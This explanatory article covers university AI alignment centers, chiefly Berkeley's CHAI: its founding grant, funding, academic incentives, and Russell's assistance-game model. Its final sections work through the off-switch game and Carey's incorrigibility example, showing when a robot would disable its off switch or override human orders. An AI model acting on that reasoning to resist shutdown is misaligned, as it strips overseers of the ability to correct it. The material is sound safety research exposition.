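# How university AI alignment centers aim to make AI safer through students and research norms

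## Alignment research at universities and the case made for it

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human values. Companies that build AI do much of this work, as do independent nonprofits. A few university groups also do it, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. These groups hope their findings will be useful, but they also justify their work by its influence on other researchers. They train PhD students, get safety papers into the main conferences, and try to change what researchers in machine learning (the study of programs that learn from data) regard as legitimate work.

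A justification of this kind is a theory of change, an organization's account of how it expects its work to lead, step by step, to the result it wants. A charity that gives out mosquito nets, for example, expects families to sleep under them, mosquitoes to bite fewer people, and malaria to fall. Writing out the steps lets anyone check each one, and a single failed step can prevent the result. The university groups want to make AI safer, but universities do not build the most powerful systems, so some company has to change what it does before the groups can achieve this.

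A university group is usually a professor, some PhD students and a few postdoctoral researchers. They choose their own research questions but have little money or computing power. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the average computer science PhD stipend is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, and training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips.

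Companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known in the field as labs. Their researchers can work directly on the models but cannot always publish what they find. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications.

Nonprofits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR try to combine a company's speed with a university's freedom. They depend on donors, many of whom have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks AI risk among its top causes. One of those donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also pays for alignment work at universities and is Transformer's main funder.

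### How an academic career in machine learning works

Alignment research at universities starts with a PhD, which is slow. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients* covers the 2,595 people who earned a US research doctorate in computing in 2024. Their median time to the degree was 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral program and 7.0 years from the start of graduate school. At that pace, a student who joined a new group in autumn 2016 would have finished in mid-2022. The student works under an adviser, who has a large say in the topic and often pays the student out of research grants.

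The student's work results in papers. Researchers in most sciences publish their best work in journals, but computing researchers prefer conferences. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu et al., 2025), a guide for the Computing Research Association, which represents North American departments and companies, ranks conference papers equal to or above journal articles. The two major machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning).

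Under the rules in NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026), authors submit anonymously. The reviewers are other researchers, many with their own submissions in the same round. They score each paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and from 1 to 6 overall. The authors reply in writing. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, then leads a discussion among the reviewers and makes a decision with a senior colleague. The process takes more than four months, from a deadline of May 6 to decisions on September 24 in NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026).

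Major machine learning conferences reject most submissions. NeurIPS's main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, or 24.5%, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 6,552 papers accepted out of 24,661, which is about 27%.

A graduate who wants to stay in academia applies to be an assistant professor, increasingly after working as a postdoctoral researcher. Some years later the university decides whether to grant tenure, which makes the post permanent. Universities rely on letters from outside researchers for both hiring and tenure decisions. *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) recommends about three letters for hiring and four or five for promotion. Few evaluators can read everything a candidate has written, so they also consider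 where it was published. They presume that papers in venues with high standards are significant, a shortcut that Amato and colleagues call useful but not definitive. Swarthmore College's computer science department sends the association's guide to the college's tenure committee with each candidate's file, partly to explain to people from other fields why conferences matter so much.

Alignment research at universities also needs money for students and computing time. Student numbers in computing have grown faster than the faculty, and competition for research funds has grown too. Amato and colleagues add that the competition varies by area, with few researchers in some national priority subjects and many applying for the same grants in others. According to Transformer, US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment, which is one reason the donors matter.

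### Who decides what counts as good research

At nearly all of these points, the judges are other researchers in the same discipline. They can check a proof or an experiment against fairly fixed standards, but significance is harder to judge. A reviewer has to decide whether the question was worth asking, and will tend to compare it with the questions the discipline already asks. Disciplinary norms are the shared standards by which researchers decide what is worth studying, publishing, funding and hiring for. NeurIPS acknowledges the resulting bias and tells its area chairs: "Unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't."

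The effects of these judgments build up over time. Suppose reviewers in 2014 reject a student's paper on how a machine might resist being switched off, reasoning that no existing machine does so. The student then has fewer publications and weaker recommendation letters, and a department hires someone else. Younger students notice and pick another topic. A decade later, few professors know the subject well enough to review a paper on it, let alone supervise a student.

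The loop can also help alignment research. One tenured professor supervises students, reviews papers, writes letters and serves on program committees, and Amato and colleagues say this work shapes the direction of the discipline. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper on how to define the field, makes the related argument that boundaries between disciplines affect what researchers read, whom they collaborate with, which trends they take seriously and whom the public treats as an expert.

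This control is tighter over careers than over ideas, because a bad review can stop a researcher from getting a job but doesn't stop anyone from reading the paper. Researchers post papers online before any review, and Adam Gleave, who founded the nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter by the time it opens.

Outsiders also cannot easily persuade the field to change its priorities at its conferences. When NeurIPS first opened a track for position papers, which argue for a view and need not report a new result, it accepted 40 of 496 submissions, about 8%.

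### How alignment stood before 2016

Alignment research developed outside this system. Transformer traces the modern field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000 and whose writings on threats to humanity's survival drew in many of today's researchers. The field's best-known thought experiment, about an AI that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else, comes from a 2003 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Much of the later discussion took place on LessWrong, an online forum, among people who had never served on a program committee and mostly had no interest in doing so.

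David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote alignment off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard who studies the inner workings of models, likened their attitude to the suspicion people feel toward a religious recruiter. Both were speaking from memory, and neither was describing 2015 in particular. But if the dismissal lasted until quite recently, computer science departments were probably no more welcoming before Russell set up the center.

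Some of this was distaste for the forum and its habits, but some of it had a better basis. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, concedes that the problems were not concrete enough and suggests that this kept away strong researchers who already thought the subject important. A PhD student needs a question that will yield a paper within a year or two, and how to make sure that future machines have the right goals is too vague for that.

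### The academic route

The academic route is the attempt to make AI safer by training researchers, publishing in mainstream venues and changing the discipline's norms. Much of it is field-building, a deliberate effort to increase the number, skill and standing of people working on a problem. *The role of academia in AI Safety* argues that academia is bureaucratic and slow, but is how the world tells science from quackery. It adds that academia has experienced people who can mentor beginners, and that the need to publish turns vague worries into solvable problems.

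The replies to that essay contain most of the objections that critics still raise. One commenter thought academia might solve alignment in a hundred years, but that the world had about ten. The same commenter argued that the need to publish pushes researchers toward current systems and small problems they can solve quickly. Another agreed that universities have talent and resources worth attracting, but expected that most individuals would get more done at a nonprofit than as graduate students. That commenter also doubted that a university with an endowed chair in AI safety would do anything new with the money, and thought it might just add "AI safety" to its press releases.

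The route has three branches, and each has to end in a changed decision at an AI developer.

University alignment centers aim to make AI safer partly through their students. The plan is that a professor trains PhD students in alignment, the graduates take jobs that give them some influence over AI, and one of them gets a developer to train, test or release a model differently. Most graduates will end up in companies whatever the professor intends. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that 70% of new AI-relevant PhDs took private-sector jobs in 2023. Getting graduates into companies is a large part of the plan, provided that they do safety work there, though university leaders tend to count these moves as a loss. A graduate who becomes a professor instead will take longer to influence developers, because their own students must first finish PhDs, but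 may train several such students. The supply of PhD students is not guaranteed. In the departments that the Computing Research Association follows over time, new enrollment in computer science doctorates fell 15% in 2025, though the number of degrees awarded reached a record.

University research can make AI safer through papers. A group has an idea, a conference accepts the paper, researchers at a lab build on it, and the lab puts the method into a system that people use. Good ideas also circulate as preprints, so conference acceptance isn't essential, but a lab still has to adopt the method, and that may be the hardest step. *Reshaping the AI Industry*, an online essay, imagines a trick that reliably solves alignment but adds 10% to the computing needed to train a model, and asks whether the industry would bother to adopt it. Labs would be much more likely to adopt a method that also improved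 their products.

The case for changing research norms is that safety papers and respected professors make the subject acceptable, which brings jobs and grants. Eventually people at the labs, who mostly trained in the same discipline, come to see some precautions as ordinary professional practice. This approach has the largest possible benefit, because a changed discipline would keep producing students and papers without the founders. It is also the vaguest, and the discipline could change alignment more than the reverse if alignment won acceptance by turning into the kind of work reviewers already liked. A commenter on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* observed that serious AI venues rarely publish anything unless it demonstrates that something works or uses theory to explain a known phenomenon.

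### The direct route, and how to test both

Labs and many nonprofits claim a more direct route from research to safer AI. Researchers study or test a particular AI system, and the company that builds it applies what they find, without waiting for students to graduate or reviewers to be persuaded. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI. But this route depends on the company, which decides who can access the model and can ignore the results.

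Each link in the two chains should leave some trace.

| Link | It holds if | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Students: a group trains them in alignment | They finish with dissertations on the subject | They drift to other topics or drop out |
| Students: graduates gain influence | They join safety teams, or become professors with alignment students of their own | They do ordinary product work or leave AI |
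| Students: a graduate changes a developer's decision | A lab trains, tests or holds back a model differently because of that person | The graduate carries out plans the lab already had |
| Papers: a main conference accepts the work | It appears in the main track at NeurIPS or ICML | It stays on forums and at workshops |
| Papers: lab researchers build on it | Their own papers use the method | Only the same circle of authors cites it |
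| Papers: a lab adopts the method | The lab's report on a released system describes it | The lab finds it too costly or never tries it |
| Norms: outsiders accept the subject | Surveys show changed opinions, and researchers with no earlier tie to alignment take it up | Old work gets a new label |
| Norms: acceptance changes careers | Departments give alignment researchers tenure, and public agencies fund them | Jobs and money still come from the same few donors |
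| Norms: the discipline changes a developer's decision | Lab staff alter a plan to meet a professional standard | Opinion moves and the labs carry on as before |
| Direct: researchers examine a particular system | They find a specific fault or remedy | The company refuses access, or the tests miss the fault |
| Direct: the company acts | It retrains, restricts or delays the system | It releases the system unchanged |

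Even if a center's influence can be traced all the way to an AI lab, it may have made no difference. The lab might have invented the same method a year later, and a student who joined its safety team might have gone there without the professor. The counterfactual effect of a center, a paper or a grant is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe this directly, but one can look for evidence in dates (such as whether the lab began before the paper came out), in who worked with whom, and in what the people involved were doing beforehand. The effect is easier to judge for a single method with a handful of inventors than for opinion across a discipline, because researchers had other reasons to change their minds about AI risk as the systems improved.

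## The founding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) began in August 2016 with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy had made risks from advanced AI a major priority earlier that year. It had already talked with Stuart Russell several times about supporting his work, and the two now began discussing a new center at Berkeley.

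Russell co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard AI textbook. He founded the center with seven other professors: Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, two computer scientists at Cornell and two at the University of Michigan. Conn reported in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) that Russell hoped "to find some excellent PhD students and postdocs" and to start training the people who would continue the research.

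Some of the possible research topics were philosophical, such as what an ideal system of values would look like and how to weigh one person's interests against another's. Others were topics a PhD student could start working on. One was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want by observing what they do. It already had a technical literature. Another was how a machine should pursue a goal like "health" when nobody has fully defined the word.

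### Why Open Philanthropy wanted a center at a university

Open Philanthropy described the center as part of an effort to build the field of AI safety, and gave three reasons for funding it. A center would make it much easier for curious researchers to learn about and discuss the subject, and some of them might then make it their career. It would also let researchers who were already committed spend more of their time on safety and do better work. And a well-funded center at a major university might firmly establish the subject within machine learning and AI.

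A nonprofit with the same budget could also have taught newcomers and freed committed researchers from other duties. But it would have struggled to earn the subject respect within the discipline, because that depends on people who are already respected there. That goal most needed a university, and it also needed the right professor. The plan depended heavily on Russell, the one suitable person Open Philanthropy had found. Open Philanthropy wrote that he seemed more focused on the risks it cared about than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. It also thought he communicated well and had a good reputation throughout the field.

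The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, but Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. He also had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology; $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency; and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Most of that was already committed or soon would be. He had applied for another $7 million to $10 million over ten years from the National Science Foundation, the main US agency for basic research, but Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the decision, which was many months away. It expected long-term money to help Russell recruit, though the grant's five years were slightly less than the median computing PhD takes.

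The center probably would not have existed in 2016 without this grant. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce a center without substantial new money, and it knew of no other donor likely to provide it soon. This is the donor's own account, which Berkeley staff reviewed before publication, but the budget figures are consistent with it. The grant made less difference to the research. Russell was already working on alignment with his students, and he and his colleagues published a paper on it in the month the center opened. Without the grant, he would presumably have kept training a few students in the subject, and the federal agency might have paid for something larger later.

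### The forecast

Open Philanthropy also recorded a prediction about the grant, giving a 50% chance that two years later the center would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reputation in the field that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers considered reasonably good. Neither condition was demanding. Russell thought the center could spend up to $2 million in its first year if it had the money, and one adviser's favorable view was enough to meet the other condition.

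Nobody seems to have published the result. Open Philanthropy's staff write such forecasts into internal documents, as Prieto explained in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (2022), and the person who made a forecast usually marks it true or false later, often when the grant comes up for renewal. The center's grant came up for renewal around the start of 2021. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743, but Prieto published only the totals and a few anonymized examples.

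The result would be little evidence of the forecaster's skill anyway. Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether the event happens, (0.5 − 1)², or not, (0.5 − 0)².

CHAI's 2019 budget was around $3 million, so it was probably spending $2 million a year by the August 2018 deadline or soon after. The advisers' view of its reputation is unknown, but Open Philanthropy later renewed the grant at more than twice the original amount, which would be odd if the advisers had thought badly of the center.

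### Whether earlier fields grew from academic centers

One of Open Philanthropy's arguments for the grant was its impression that successful philanthropic efforts to build new fields very commonly included funding new academic centers. It was still investigating the question, and Luke Muehlhauser, who did the research, published the findings a year later. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes several fields that donors had tried to build up. It concludes that most of the obvious methods, which include centers, workshops, fellowships, courses and professorships, have been tried and often work.

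He studied bioethics most thoroughly. Until the 1960s, American doctors were the presumed authorities on medical ethics. Then heart transplants and other new treatments raised ethical questions, as did scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. Most of the medical profession saw these questions as a distraction from practicing medicine. Theologians and philosophers took up the questions instead, and donors gave these scholars places to work.

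In 1969, Willard Gaylin and Daniel Callahan founded the Hastings Center with money from two individual donors, including John D. Rockefeller III, and from the Rockefeller Foundation and a federal humanities agency. It hired researchers, invited visiting scholars and started a journal that soon led the field. In 1971, the Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Its early recruits wrote the *Belmont Report*, on the ethics of research with human subjects, and *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which became a standard textbook.

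When government commissions and courts needed experts on these subjects in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists were ready. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did, and they could teach from the bioethicists' textbook. Hospitals changed even faster. In a 1983 survey, 4.3% of hospitals had ethics committees. Two years later, after a presidential commission had published a model law for setting up these committees, 60% did.

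Muehlhauser estimated that all this cost donors $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He thought the field would have grown much more slowly without them, but said it was hard to be sure.

This is about as good a result as a donor could hope for, and it supports the case for founding centers. But Muehlhauser thought the donors had also been lucky. He quoted the historian Robert Baker, who argued that the American Medical Association had left ethics to each doctor's conscience from 1903 through the 1970s, so no one in the profession could speak for it when new technologies raised hard ethical questions. European doctors faced the same technologies, but their professional societies had kept their authority over ethics, and bioethicists there stayed in a secondary role. If Baker is right, centers worked so well in America because the medical profession had not kept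 that authority.

Machine learning researchers in 2016 had neglected alignment, much as American doctors had neglected ethics, but they still decided what counted as good machine learning. The bioethicists also had help from outside the medical profession. Courts and commissions took their advice, and in 1988 the body that accredits American hospitals began to require ethics committees or an equivalent. Russell's center, by contrast, would have to persuade researchers who were free to ignore it.

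Law and economics, the economic analysis of legal rules, is a closer match because its supporters set out to change an academic discipline from within. Henry Manne, a law professor, ran seminars that taught economics to law professors and judges, founded the first law school center for the subject, and set up fellowships for economics students who wanted law degrees. Of the 33 fellows, 16 got academic jobs. In the 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation started paying for programs at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to keep up, and eight more followed between 1986 and 1989.

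But by then law and economics was already becoming part of mainstream legal scholarship, so most of these centers promoted an idea that was spreading anyway. The field also offered papers that were unusually easy to write. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, joked that he got tenure for pointing out that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. If critics were right that alignment's problems were still too vague in 2016, it had no similar supply of easy results.

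Muehlhauser also looked at two fields that barely grew, cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (a proposal to build things atom by atom with tiny machines). Supporters of both sought publicity before they had done much technical work, and they dismissed scientists in neighboring fields, who responded by shutting them out. Muehlhauser was very unsure how much this mattered, since both fields may have stalled because their central claims were doubtful. Still, alignment had also developed outside the neighboring field of AI, and a center led by the co-author of the standard AI textbook was a sensible way to avoid the same exclusion.

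Open Philanthropy's historical claim is therefore correct but weak. Centers were common in the successful fields Muehlhauser described, but he did not count how many were founded in fields that failed, so we can't tell how much founding one improves a field's chances. He also chose his cases partly for their resemblance to AI risk research and partly because good sources existed, and people are more likely to write histories of fields that succeeded.

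### What the center set out to do

Open Philanthropy, the center's funder, hoped that safety would have a secure place within machine learning. The center's goal was broader, as Russell wanted to change how everyone in the discipline builds AI. In the usual approach, which he calls the standard model of AI, a machine pursues a fixed objective that it treats as fully known. The center proposed a new model in which the machine is uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behavior.

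In *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) and his staff argued that solutions are irrelevant if people ignore them, and that the new model had to become the mainstream's normal approach rather than stay within "a relatively small and cloistered AI safety community." They therefore sent most of their papers to the most selective general conferences, including the large machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and meetings on robotics and on reasoning under uncertainty.

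To spread the ideas beyond the papers, Russell wrote a book for general readers, *Human Compatible* (2019), and put the new model into a revised edition of his textbook. The textbook may matter more than its single mention in the progress report suggests. Bioethicists gained much of their influence by writing the book that medical schools had available when they began to require ethics courses, and AI courses already used Russell's textbook. The staff also gave keynote talks at AI conferences and advised governments.

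The center could meet one of these two goals without meeting the other. Conferences could accept hundreds of safety papers, and universities could hire the people who wrote them, while everyone else kept building systems with fixed objectives. Open Philanthropy would then have much of what it paid for, but Russell would still have failed to replace the standard model.

### Size and output

By April 2022, the center was far larger than a typical university group. It had 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, 5 staff and about 30 graduate students and postdocs, roughly 25 of them PhD students. It operated within Berkeley's main AI laboratory and had branches at Cornell and Michigan. Eight graduate students had joined between mid-2020 and the end of 2021.

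CHAI researchers published 54 papers in those 18 months. Many reached the conferences in the plan, including eight that Russell listed in the main program at NeurIPS in 2020 and three in its workshops. This is good evidence that people associated with an alignment center could publish in mainstream venues, but weaker evidence that reviewers had accepted alignment. Some of the listed papers were clearly about safety, including one on preventing unwanted side effects and another on why machines may tend to seek power. Others, such as a general method for combining several learning programs, could have come from almost any good machine learning group. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, which was about the center's own approach, appeared at a workshop, where it shared a prize for best paper.

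Russell and his staff believed their papers had helped make AI safety respectable. They may have been right, but they were reporting on their own work and offered no measure of what other researchers thought.

The next report, Russell's *Progress Report* (2023), covered May 2022 through April 2023 and reported 32 papers by student researchers. This figure can't be compared with the earlier rate of 36 a year, which included papers by faculty and affiliates. One of the new papers drew wide attention for presenting a simple strategy that beat Go programs stronger than any human player, although, in Russell's words, "no human would fall for" it. The paper, which ICML accepted in 2023, showed that even a system with superhuman results could have a glaring weakness. Any machine learning reviewer could judge the experiment, whatever they thought about the future of AI.

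The center was growing more slowly by then. It added three postdocs and four affiliated faculty that year, but only two graduate students. Four students completed PhDs.

### Who has paid for the center

Open Philanthropy remained the main donor. In 2019, it added $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs. In January 2021, it renewed the original grant with $11,955,246 over five years to expand research and student training. That is about $2.4 million a year, more than double the first grant's rate but well short of the $7 million Russell had once hoped to spend.

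The three Open Philanthropy grants total about $17.7 million. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* lists just over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy as of June 2022. Open Philanthropy revised the amount of the renewal in April 2024, which probably added more than $500,000. The EA Forum page also lists two smaller funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave almost $780,000, and Effective Altruism Funds, which gave a little more than $120,000. Open Philanthropy gave about 95% of the money from these three funders.

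Open Philanthropy also supported the center through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that works with university researchers. In July 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, the nonprofit received $403,890 to hire contractors and part-time staff to help the center. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* describes a 2019 grant of $705,000 that paid partly for machine learning researchers. Open Philanthropy later gave $500,000 over two years for the center's interns' stipends, software and computing. The three grants add another $1.6 million to the donor's support.

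Government money has played a small part. The center held its first government-funded workshop in October 2022, six years after it opened. The National Science Foundation paid for 51 people to spend a weekend in Berkeley working on a research agenda for AI systems whose safety could be proved. They included specialists in AI, control theory, safety engineering, philosophy and law. But in his 2023 report, Russell still described the center as dependent on gifts from independent donors. This is a weakness for a center that hoped to make its subject a normal part of computer science, because the discipline's usual funders had not taken over from the donor that started it.

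The five-year 2021 renewal ended around January 2026. Open Philanthropy, under either of its names, does not appear to have announced another general grant to the center, and it is unclear who has paid for most of the center's work since then.

### The center in 2026

CHAI has continued to bring researchers together at an annual workshop, which drew over 150 people online in 2021 and over 200 to a conference center on the California coast in 2023. CHAI reported record attendance at the eighth workshop, in 2024. For the tenth, on June 4–7, 2026, the organizers planned to invite about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers, according to CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). They applied the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule helps company researchers speak frankly, but it also makes it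 harder for outsiders to trace what the meetings lead to.

The workshop was open to people with no connection to the center, and the organizers guaranteed a place to anyone whose poster they accepted. The call for posters listed 15 topics, including the safety of large language models, AI governance, and the formal verification of software. One topic covered both human-AI collaboration and assistance games, the mathematical form of Russell's new model.

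## The attempt to replace AI's standard model with assistance games

Assistance games began as the center's proposal for rebuilding AI as a whole. The proposal is a good test of whether a university group can change a discipline through its papers, because the idea is specific, it has a known starting date, and researchers can check who has used it.

### Russell's three principles

A fixed objective, as in the standard model, works for chess, where the only goal is to win. It goes wrong when it leaves out something people care about. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Russell's textbook describes a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so it keeps dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. In his 2022 progress report, Russell gave a real example, arguing that social media systems that choose what people see to maximize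 engagement have pushed users toward extremes.

Writing objectives more carefully would help only so far. According to Quanta Magazine (2020), Russell believes nobody can include every goal, exception and caveat with the right weights, or even know what they all are. A capable machine with the wrong objective would also tend to resist correction, even without a survival instinct, because it can achieve little when it is switched off.

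Russell proposed to build machines on three principles instead:

1. The machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer.
2. The machine is explicitly uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behavior provides evidence about them.

Russell describes the new model as strictly more general than the standard one, since a machine with a fixed objective is the case where uncertainty about the objective is zero. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he predicted that this special case would become less and less tenable as machines moved into the real world, because people cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly.

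### What an assistance game is

Two months before the center opened, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) put these ideas into mathematical form. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a Berkeley PhD student, wrote it with Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell. Researchers now usually call their model an assistance game.

Assistance games grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone and infers a reward function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is. The machine can't simply adopt that function as its own. A robot that watches people in the morning and learns that they want coffee should aim to get them coffee, not to have coffee itself. That flaw is easy to fix. The assumption that the person acts efficiently, as if no robot were there, is a harder problem. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would go slowly, explain the steps and point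 out where the spare coffee is.

So an assistance game has two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward, although only the human knows what it depends on. The formal definition has these parts:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example: a robot that helps someone cook |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | What is on the counter and the stove |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | The actions open to the human and to the robot | Chopping, stirring, pointing, asking |
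| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | Onions on high heat will probably burn |
| Θ | The possible values of θ, a parameter that only the human observes | How much the cook values speed over taste |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | The reward, which is the same for both players | How good the meal is by the cook's own standards |
| P₀ | The probabilities of each starting state and each θ, which both players know | What cooks in general tend to want |
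| γ | A discount factor between 0 and 1 | How much less a later reward counts |

The game begins with a randomly drawn starting state and value of θ. On each turn, both players see the state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and collect the reward. The best pair of strategies maximizes the expected sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) over all turns t. Because the reward depends on θ, the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by revealing it, so the robot has a reason to ask questions without being programmed to do so.

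In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, in any mix. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. A human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that started with no idea of θ and assumed the human chose as if working alone would then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. The human should therefore make one of each, giving up 0.04 to gain 3.2. Making one of each is better whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. Doing a task in the ordinary way is often a poor way to teach it, so a designer should expect people to do it differently when teaching a robot.

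The drawback of assistance games is the computation needed to solve them, because a strategy can depend on everything that has happened so far and the robot has to keep a probability for every possible θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two-player game reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole state, which makes it exponentially easier to solve than cooperative games with hidden information in general, though still hard.

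### Why an uncertain machine would keep its off switch

In *The Off-Switch Game*, the same four researchers (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) then asked whether such a robot would let people turn it off. In the game they analyzed, the robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its switch. It can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

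Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The robot doesn't know which. Acting at once is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

If the robot waits, a perfectly informed human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The robot gains 4 by leaving its switch alone, although nobody has told it to obey, because its only objective is the human's benefit and the human's decision contains information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is rational, waiting for that decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

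People make mistakes, however. Let the human make the wrong choice with probability e, whichever case it is. The good action now goes ahead with probability 1 − e, and the bad one with probability e. Waiting is worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e.

This is more than 4 only while e is below one third.

| Chance that the human errs | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Better choice for the robot |
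|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | Wait |
| 10% | 4 | 6.8 | Wait |
| 1/3 | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | Act |

The paper assumed a milder form of human error, in which people make big mistakes less often than small ones. With a moderate amount of noise (β = 10), the human would wrongly stop the good action 27% of the time but wrongly allow the bad one only 12%. Waiting would be worth about 5.4, so the robot would still defer. A year later, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and found that the choice depends on only five statistics.

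A robot may be working correctly when it stops deferring to an unreliable human. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors gave the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not give the toddler an off switch.

Certainty also removes the robot's incentive to leave its off switch working. Suppose the robot is sure that the action is worth exactly 4, the same as its earlier average. Acting and waiting for a perfect human both yield 4, so the robot gains nothing from the switch. If the human errs at all, waiting yields only 4(1 − e), and the robot does better by disabling the switch. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) used a different model of imperfect human decisions and also concluded that a machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

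The robot doesn't have to be completely certain for this to matter. If the chance that the action is good rises from 0.8 to 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the person's error rate. The robot therefore overrides anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time.

Designers can't simply make the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be unable to tell which actions are worth proposing. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. They also acknowledged that the game includes only one decision and that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for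 itself.

### Objections to the theory

The off-switch result depends on the robot having roughly the right picture of what people might want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed what can happen if it doesn't. (CIRL is the original abbreviation for an assistance game. Carey's work had funding from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

In his example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the action is worth either 2 or −50. A safe alternative is always worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the machine computes 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty machine is still uncertain about θ and still learns about it from the human's orders, but this no longer helps because it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action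 whatever the human says. In the 5% of cases where the machine is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50. This lowers the average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the human can gain in all the other cases combined.

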